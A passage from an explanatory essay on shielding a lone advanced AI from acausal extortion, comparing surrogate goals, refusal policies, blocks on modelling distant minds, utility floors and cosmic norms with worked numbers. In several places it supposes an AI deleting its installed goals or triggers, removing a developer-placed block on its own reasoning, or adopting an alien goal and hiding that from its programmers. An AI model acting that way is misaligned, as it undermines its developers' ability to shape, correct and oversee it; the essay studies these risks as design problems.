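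Yudkowsky suggests making the extra goal more durable by having the AI dislike a class of events that would happen at least once even if nobody threatened the AI. Deleting the goal would no longer prevent all such events, and would leave nobody to prevent the ones that happen naturally. The AI would have to care enough about these events to spend a little effort preventing them, but not so much that it neglected everything else.

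This conflicts with Baumann's advice to choose something very rare. The events would also have to happen in the AI's own region, because continuing to dislike natural spheres elsewhere would do little to prevent them.

### Valuing the goal itself

Baumann suggests that the AI could commit to keeping its new values, perhaps by valuing their preservation for its own sake. The AI would then count deleting them as a loss. Deleting its wish to keep them at the same time would not avoid this, because its current values would count that as a loss too. The AI therefore has a reason to preserve this preference, unlike Yudkowsky's piece of paper.

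The AI's preference for keeping its surrogate goal must be strong enough to outweigh the expected losses from threats the goal attracts. If each threat causes a loss of 91 by the AI's new values, and the AI expects a thousand of them, it must count losing the goal as worse than a loss of 91,000. Developers could hardly estimate that number in advance. They could make the preference absolute, but Baumann, crediting the researcher Johannes Treutlein, notes that an agent may later discover good reasons to change its values. An AI that could never change them might be stuck with a moral mistake or a badly chosen surrogate.

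A narrower preference would leave more room for correction. The AI could insist only on disliking spheres as much as it dislikes suffering, however much that turns out to be. This would stop it from deleting the surrogate but not from adding a second one. The preference would also have to cover any successor the AI builds, or the AI could keep its own values and hand its decisions to a successor that ignores spheres.

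An extortioner would have to know about this preference as well as the surrogate goal. It might infer that an AI sensible enough to adopt a surrogate goal would also try to protect it, but that wouldn't show that the attempt succeeded. Baumann is unsure how to implement such a commitment. An extortioner with a detailed model of the AI could check how well the commitment survives many rewrites of the AI, while one that reasons about AIs in general could rely only on the share of them that keep their surrogate goals.

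### Waiting to activate the goal

A dormant surrogate goal, which takes effect only under threat, avoids the problem for a while. Baumann thinks an agent still following its original goals has no incentive to remove the trigger. In the running example, the trigger reduces the AI's expected loss by those goals from 55 to 5, so the AI should want to keep it.

This argument was about agents who can interact, where the trigger can cause a threatener to choose a different target. A lone AI cannot cause a distant extortioner to change its policy, so an AI that reasons causally would see no benefit in the trigger, which could only make it hand over monuments for nothing. The AI has to care about what the extortioner predicts as well as what its own actions cause.

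Even then, the AI may be tempted to disable the trigger when it infers a threat against the sphere. By its original values, it will lose 10 if the trigger takes effect and it concedes, but nothing if it disables the trigger and refuses. Developers could make the trigger respond immediately, but a lone AI discovers threats by reasoning and might disable the trigger when it first suspects one. An extortioner that foresees this will threaten suffering instead, so the AI must be willing to leave the trigger alone even after it sees that this will cause an immediate loss.

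A dormant goal may also never switch off once it takes effect, because an AI never learns whether an acausal threat has been carried out or abandoned. When people make threats, the target usually does learn this. If the goal stays on, the AI would have as much time to consider deleting it as if it had been active from the start.

### Keeping the old values and adopting only the policy

Baumann thinks reflective consistency is not a problem for an updateless agent, because it doesn't need to change its values. It can keep caring only about suffering and adopt a policy of responding to sphere threats as it responds to threats of suffering.

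Neither problem Baumann describes arises in the same form. The AI doesn't mind if someone makes a sphere, so it has no reason to adopt a second surrogate goal to deflect sphere threats, and it has no added goal to delete. It also doesn't need to hide from itself that sphere threats are harmless, because it concedes to them so that extortioners won't threaten suffering instead.

However, the AI loses the restraint that a real dislike of spheres would give it. Given its original values, it would prefer to concede less often to both kinds of threat as long as extortioners keep threatening spheres. In the earlier example, conceding a quarter of the time instead of half was worthwhile only if at least nine in ten extortioners threatened spheres. An updateless AI should therefore keep conceding half the time if it thinks more than one in ten would go back to threatening suffering.

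The AI therefore has to allow for the extortioners' foresight when it chooses its policy, and it could misjudge how many of them would notice a change. An AI with a real surrogate goal doesn't have to make this judgment, because it cares whether sphere threats are carried out and so takes them seriously. But it may want to delete the goal. Developers could try to combine the advantages of both approaches by having the AI concede as often as it would have chosen to if it had expected only threats of suffering. The AI would then need a reason to keep following that rule after it had worked out a rate that seemed better by its original values.

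The policy also lasts only as long as the AI remains updateless. An AI that started to judge each threat by what it now knows would refuse to give up anything to prevent the creation of a sphere. An extortioner that expected this would threaten to cause suffering instead, just as it would if it expected the AI to delete a surrogate goal.

Intelligence alone may not lead an AI to become updateless and stay that way. The Center on Long-Term Risk cautions that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves, so a later AI's attitudes may depend on those of the people and AIs that came before it. An AI that reasons causally, for example, would judge a change to its decision theory by the change's effects, and adopting an updateless policy has no effect in a region the AI cannot influence. A distant extortioner therefore could not assume that reflection leads every AI to the same policy.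 It would need to know something about how the AI started out, including how its developers trained it to reason about agents that predict it.

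## Comparison with refusing to yield and with not modelling extortioners

A surrogate goal is hard to instill, hard for a distant extortioner to discover, and tempting for the AI to delete. It is worth using only if simpler defenses leave the AI exposed to harm that the surrogate goal would prevent.

### Never giving in

An AI could refuse every threat. An extortioner that predicts this has no reason to threaten it, so the AI loses nothing. In the running example, an AI that had a surrogate goal and conceded half the time would still lose 5 on average. An AI that refuses every threat also doesn't have to guess which objects extortioners could easily make.

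The policy fails if the extortioner wrongly expects a concession, or has bound itself to follow through whatever the AI does, and the AI then suffers the full harm of 100. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni warns against assuming that others will adapt to a fixed policy. He is discussing agents who resolve to reject unfair demands, but his argument applies equally to refusing threats. If an agent ignores the other side's commitments to avoid being exploited, the other side may ignore the agent's commitments for the same reason and demand more.

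The conflict would disappear if nearly all capable agents settled on the same fair policy. DiGiovanni doubts they would, because agents who accept the same decision theory can still model a problem differently or pay attention to different evidence. Being updateless doesn't solve this, because two updateless agents may start with different beliefs about which of them will give way.

A forum post, *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, proposes a less rigid policy of refusing just often enough that threats don't pay. In its version of Chicken, a fair arrangement is worth 2 to each driver, and a driver who never swerves gets 5 if the other one does. If the other driver swerves 97 percent of the time, the stubborn driver expects slightly less than 2 and would have done better to cooperate. The driver who usually swerves crashes, and loses 100, only 3 percent of the time, whereas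 a driver who always refused to yield to a stubborn opponent would crash every time.

This helps much less in the running example. The AI can concede at most one time in six before threats become profitable, which reduces its average loss when threatened from 100 to 85. The policy works well in Chicken because a crash is also terrible for the driver making the threat. If the extortioner lost 100 by following through, the AI could concede about 91 percent of the time without making threats profitable, and its average loss would be 18. The AI also has to know roughly what the extortioner would gain or lose, and the post recommends always refusing when the target knows nothing about this.

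Refusal can also provoke extortioners to punish AIs that commit to it, because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a commitment never to give in harms the other side, while a surrogate goal does not. Baumann therefore suggests, in his Center on Long-Term Risk post, adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment targets the surrogate.

His suggestion has two difficulties for a lone AI. Once the AI dislikes platinum spheres, a punishment that creates them is a loss to it, so it may no longer want to refuse. Extortioners might also foresee the plan and ignore the surrogate goal because it makes refusal safer for the AI. Combining a surrogate goal with refusal seems most promising for an AI that would refuse every threat anyway. Its refusals already deny extortioners any gain, so adding the surrogate goal doesn't leave them worse off, and it can still make some mistaken threats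 harmless.

### Not thinking about distant minds

Yudkowsky has proposed designing the first advanced AI so that it does not think about alien civilizations at all. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives blackmail as one reason. An AI might model a distant superintelligence that wants paperclips and conclude that the superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. The entry also lists the risks that a detailed model of a hostile superintelligence could escape the AI's control, that the AI could come to believe it was living in a simulation run by such a superintelligence, and that it could create sentient beings while modeling an alien civilization.

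An AI that never thinks about extortioners cannot infer a threat or work out what the extortioner wants. An extortioner that knows this has no more reason to threaten it than to threaten an AI that always refuses. Ignorance may even be more dependable than refusal, because it keeps the AI from learning that a particular extortioner is certain to follow through, which could make an AI that intends to refuse give in.

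However, ignorance protects an AI only if the extortioner knows about it. If the extortioner can only reason about a population of AIs, and those that do think about extortioners concede half the time, threats remain profitable until more than two thirds of the population is ignorant. Below that share, an ignorant AI receives the same threats as the others but never complies. If the extortioner can't predict which AIs will comply and carries out its threats against those that don't, the ignorant AI loses 100 each time without finding out.

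According to Arbital, no known task requires an AI that only does limited work for people to think about distant superintelligences. A lone AI that controls its whole region has no such limit, and would need to consider the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a large universe, to judge whether it might someday meet a rival. If it could not ask whether other civilizations exist, it could not establish that it was a lone AI, and it would give up any benefits of acausal trade.

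An AI that is blocked from modelling extortioners might remove the block. A forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, describes an AI that notices a strange gap in its thinking about distant superintelligences. Its creators probably put the gap there to protect it, but the AI cannot rule out that an alien mind has already manipulated it and is posing as its creators, so it removes the block to check. The scenario shows how a block could arouse suspicion, but it assumes the block is incomplete, because the AI must be able to think about alien minds to suspect them. The post proposes making the AI resistant to manipulation instead, but acknowledges that it offers no way to do so.

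A commenter on the Arbital entry raises a related objection, that an AI with enough computing power to simulate a superintelligence would probably also reason about its own thinking, so its developers would need it to judge its own weaknesses accurately anyway. The reply is that the danger concerns an AI whose goals keep it from using all its abilities. Such an AI could end up running a smaller, hostile mind without that restraint.

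Developers could give an AI a surrogate goal before preventing it from thinking about extortioners. The AI would then treat threats against its original and surrogate goals alike by ignoring both, and an extortioner that wrongly expected a response might target the harmless surrogate. But the AI could never change an unsuitable surrogate, and it could not use a dormant one, which takes effect only when the AI recognizes a threat.

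### A limit on how bad things can get

Stuart Armstrong's proposal in *Change utility, reduce extortion* reduces the size of threats. He considers an AI with an unbounded utility function, so that however bad an outcome is, an extortioner can always threaten something worse. Armstrong would find a level of utility so low that the world would almost certainly never reach it unless some AI deliberately made things that bad. Call this level *L*. The AI's utility function *U* then becomes

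*U*′ = max(*U*, *L*).

The AI treats any outcome worse than *L* as no worse than *L*, so an extortioner gains no further influence by threatening such an outcome. The world should almost never fall below *L* by accident, so this indifference should rarely affect the AI's other decisions. Armstrong also describes a version in which the AI still prefers less terrible outcomes below *L*, but an extortioner would aim for exactly *L*. He calls such measures crude hacks and does not expect them to eliminate extortion.

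If the limit in the running example capped the AI's loss from a threat at 40, an extortioner that knew about the limit would have no reason to create more suffering than that. An AI that conceded half the time would lose 25 on average instead of 55. If refusing meant the threat was certain to be carried out, the AI would still prefer to concede, since it would lose 10 instead of 40. An extortioner that didn't know about the limit might still cause the full harm of 100, and the AI would care too little about preventing it.

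The limit is hard to set for an AI that cares about suffering everywhere. In a vast universe, the suffering one extortioner causes is a tiny part of the total, so a limit high enough that natural suffering would never reach it could leave room for enormous threats. The AI could instead set a separate limit for each region, but it would need to know how bad things can naturally become in places it has never observed.

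Readers of Armstrong's post also noticed that an extortioner can threaten to withhold something good. If utility has no upper limit, losing a huge potential benefit can be as bad as suffering a huge harm. An extortioner could even let the AI become very well off before threatening to take everything away. Capping utility would prevent this, but Armstrong does not want to give up the chance of unbounded benefits. Acausal extortioners have fewer ways to make such threats. A distant extortioner can't take away anything in the AI's region, but it could refuse to create happy lives in its own region that it would otherwise have created.

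A lower limit has a clear advantage over a surrogate goal because the AI has little reason to remove it. By its new values, restoring the old utility function would only expose it to larger threats. The two defenses can also work together. If the AI's dislike of suffering is limited but its dislike of platinum spheres is not, an extortioner that wants a larger threat has to make a larger sphere, though the AI might then concede more often.

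### Relying on norms

Distant agents might discourage extortion themselves. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a forum post for people anxious about the subject, quotes Andrew Critch's argument that dealings between pairs of distant civilizations are not the best way to understand acausal trade. He thinks a civilization would do better to work out what many others value, since they could all reward it at once. They could also support shared norms by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch expects them to reach such agreements mostly by reasoning about one another's arguments, which takes much less computing power than simulation.

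A norm against extortion could deter the extortioner in the running example if breaking it meant losing trade worth more than the 4 it expects to gain from a threat. The norm would have less influence on an extortioner that wanted nothing from anyone else. Other civilizations would also have to infer who was breaking the norm, because they can't observe violations. If they could predict only that agents of a certain kind often make threats, they might refuse to trade with all such agents, including those that never threaten anyone. Such an agent would then have little reason to obey the norm.

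The content of the norms is also uncertain. Critch thinks respect for boundaries is probably widely shared, but an extortioner that creates suffering in its own region does not physically cross anyone's boundary. He also strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers how norms might arise among the most powerful agents in the universe, which he calls the cosmic host. Advanced civilizations might come to want similar things as they develop, or they might coordinate by modeling one another's choices. Even agents in conflict might support a norm that would bring peace, just as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. But he allows that the host could be uncoordinated or divided by conflict.

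Even a well-coordinated host might not protect a lone AI. Bostrom describes how the host could influence regions beyond its reach by predicting how agents there behave and basing its actions elsewhere on those predictions. Extortion works the same way. He also mentions that more powerful civilizations may have more say over the norms, in which case a norm could require weaker AIs to hand over resources. An AI committed to refusing every threat would then have to decide whether punishment for breaking a norm counted as a threat.

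Norms and surrogate goals are compatible, since norms could reduce the number of threats and a surrogate could limit the harm from the rest. A norm might also make the surrogate more useful. Bostrom compares cosmic norms to the Geneva Conventions, which restrict how countries fight without ending war. Distant agents might similarly come to expect that any threat will target something harmless. If an AI followed a general rule for surrogate threats, extortioners would then not have to guess which surrogate it had chosen.

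### Whether anyone would make acausal threats

A skeptic could answer that these defenses are unnecessary because extortioners would seldom or never carry out acausal threats. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes a 2014 statement by Yudkowsky about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who failed to help create it. Yudkowsky argues that by the time the AI could punish anyone, doing so would use up resources and could not cause the past to have gone better. He acknowledges that this argument relies on causal decision theory, and that many challenges to that theory also weaken the argument.

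Yudkowsky's other objection does not depend on causal reasoning. An extortioner would most like its target to believe a threat that the extortioner never carries out. The target should therefore concede only if it knows the extortioner well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky sees no reason for the target to learn that much about the extortioner when doing so would give the extortioner a reason to carry out the threat.

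A reader commenting on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* replies that following through could still be worthwhile if it made the target even slightly more likely to cooperate. In the running example, it would have to make the AI considerably more likely to concede. An extortioner that follows through expects 4 if the AI concedes half the time. One that only bluffs never loses the 2, so it does better if the AI concedes to more than 40 percent of bluffs. Real threats are therefore worth making only if the AI can often recognize a bluff. If it can't, the extortioner should bluff, and an AI that realizes this should refuse.

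The post argues that humans cannot model a superintelligence in nearly enough detail for extortion to work. This is reassuring for anxious readers but has little bearing on a lone AI, which might have the resources of many star systems. Another commenter on the post agrees that extortion of humans by AIs probably doesn't work, but worries that the argument will no longer apply once advanced AI exists.

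Skeptics also point out that possible extortioners want conflicting things. If one threatens the AI unless it builds monuments and another threatens it unless it leaves the land empty, the AI cannot satisfy both. Suppose it faces the first kind with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*, and either would certainly inflict a harm of 100 if refused. The AI's expected loss is 100*a* if it leaves the land empty and 10 + 100*b* if it builds the monuments, where 10 is the loss from building them. It should build only if *a* is more than ten percentage points higher than *b*.

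An AI that knows nothing about distant agents has no reason to think that extortioners making one demand are more common than those making a conflicting one, so it should ignore both. But a lone AI could estimate which demands are widespread by studying how civilizations develop, since agents with very different goals might still have some demands in common. Extortioners may also carry out threats even when their demands conflict. If both have already committed to their threats, the AI will suffer one of the threats whatever it does, and a surrogate goal that both had taken into account would make that threat harmless.

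DiGiovanni also expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks many of the arguments for this are overconfident. Some agreement would always have left the parties better off than conflict does, yet an agent that is unsure what the other side will do may still think it worth risking conflict.

### How likely executed threats have to be

The case for a surrogate goal therefore depends on how likely the AI thinks it is that an extortioner would otherwise carry out a threat against its original goal. Suppose that half of the extortioners who would carry out such a threat target the surrogate goal instead, and that the AI loses 0.1 per possible extortioner through extra concessions or design mistakes. The table shows what the surrogate goal is then worth by the AI's original values.

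| Chance of an executed threat without a surrogate goal | Situation in which this might apply | Net value of the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Extortioners always threaten, and the AI refuses half the time | +24.9 |
| 2% | The AI always refuses, and one extortioner in fifty misjudges it | +0.9 |
| 0.2% | Mistakes are ten times rarer | 0 |
| 0.01% | The skeptics are almost certainly right | −0.1 |

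A surrogate goal can be worth having even if an AI thinks executed threats are unlikely, because the possible harm is so much larger than the assumed loss from adopting the goal. But someone who shares the skeptics' confidence would do better without one. The other defenses also make a surrogate goal less valuable. If a lower limit on utility reduced the harm of an executed threat from 100 to 40, the surrogate goal would be worth having only if the chance of such a threat was above 0.5 percent.

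The reason for expecting threats to be carried out matters as much as the probability that they will be. If all the threats came from extortioners that had committed to creating suffering regardless of what the AI cares about, none would switch to threatening the surrogate goal, and the surrogate goal would be worth −0.1 in every row of the table.
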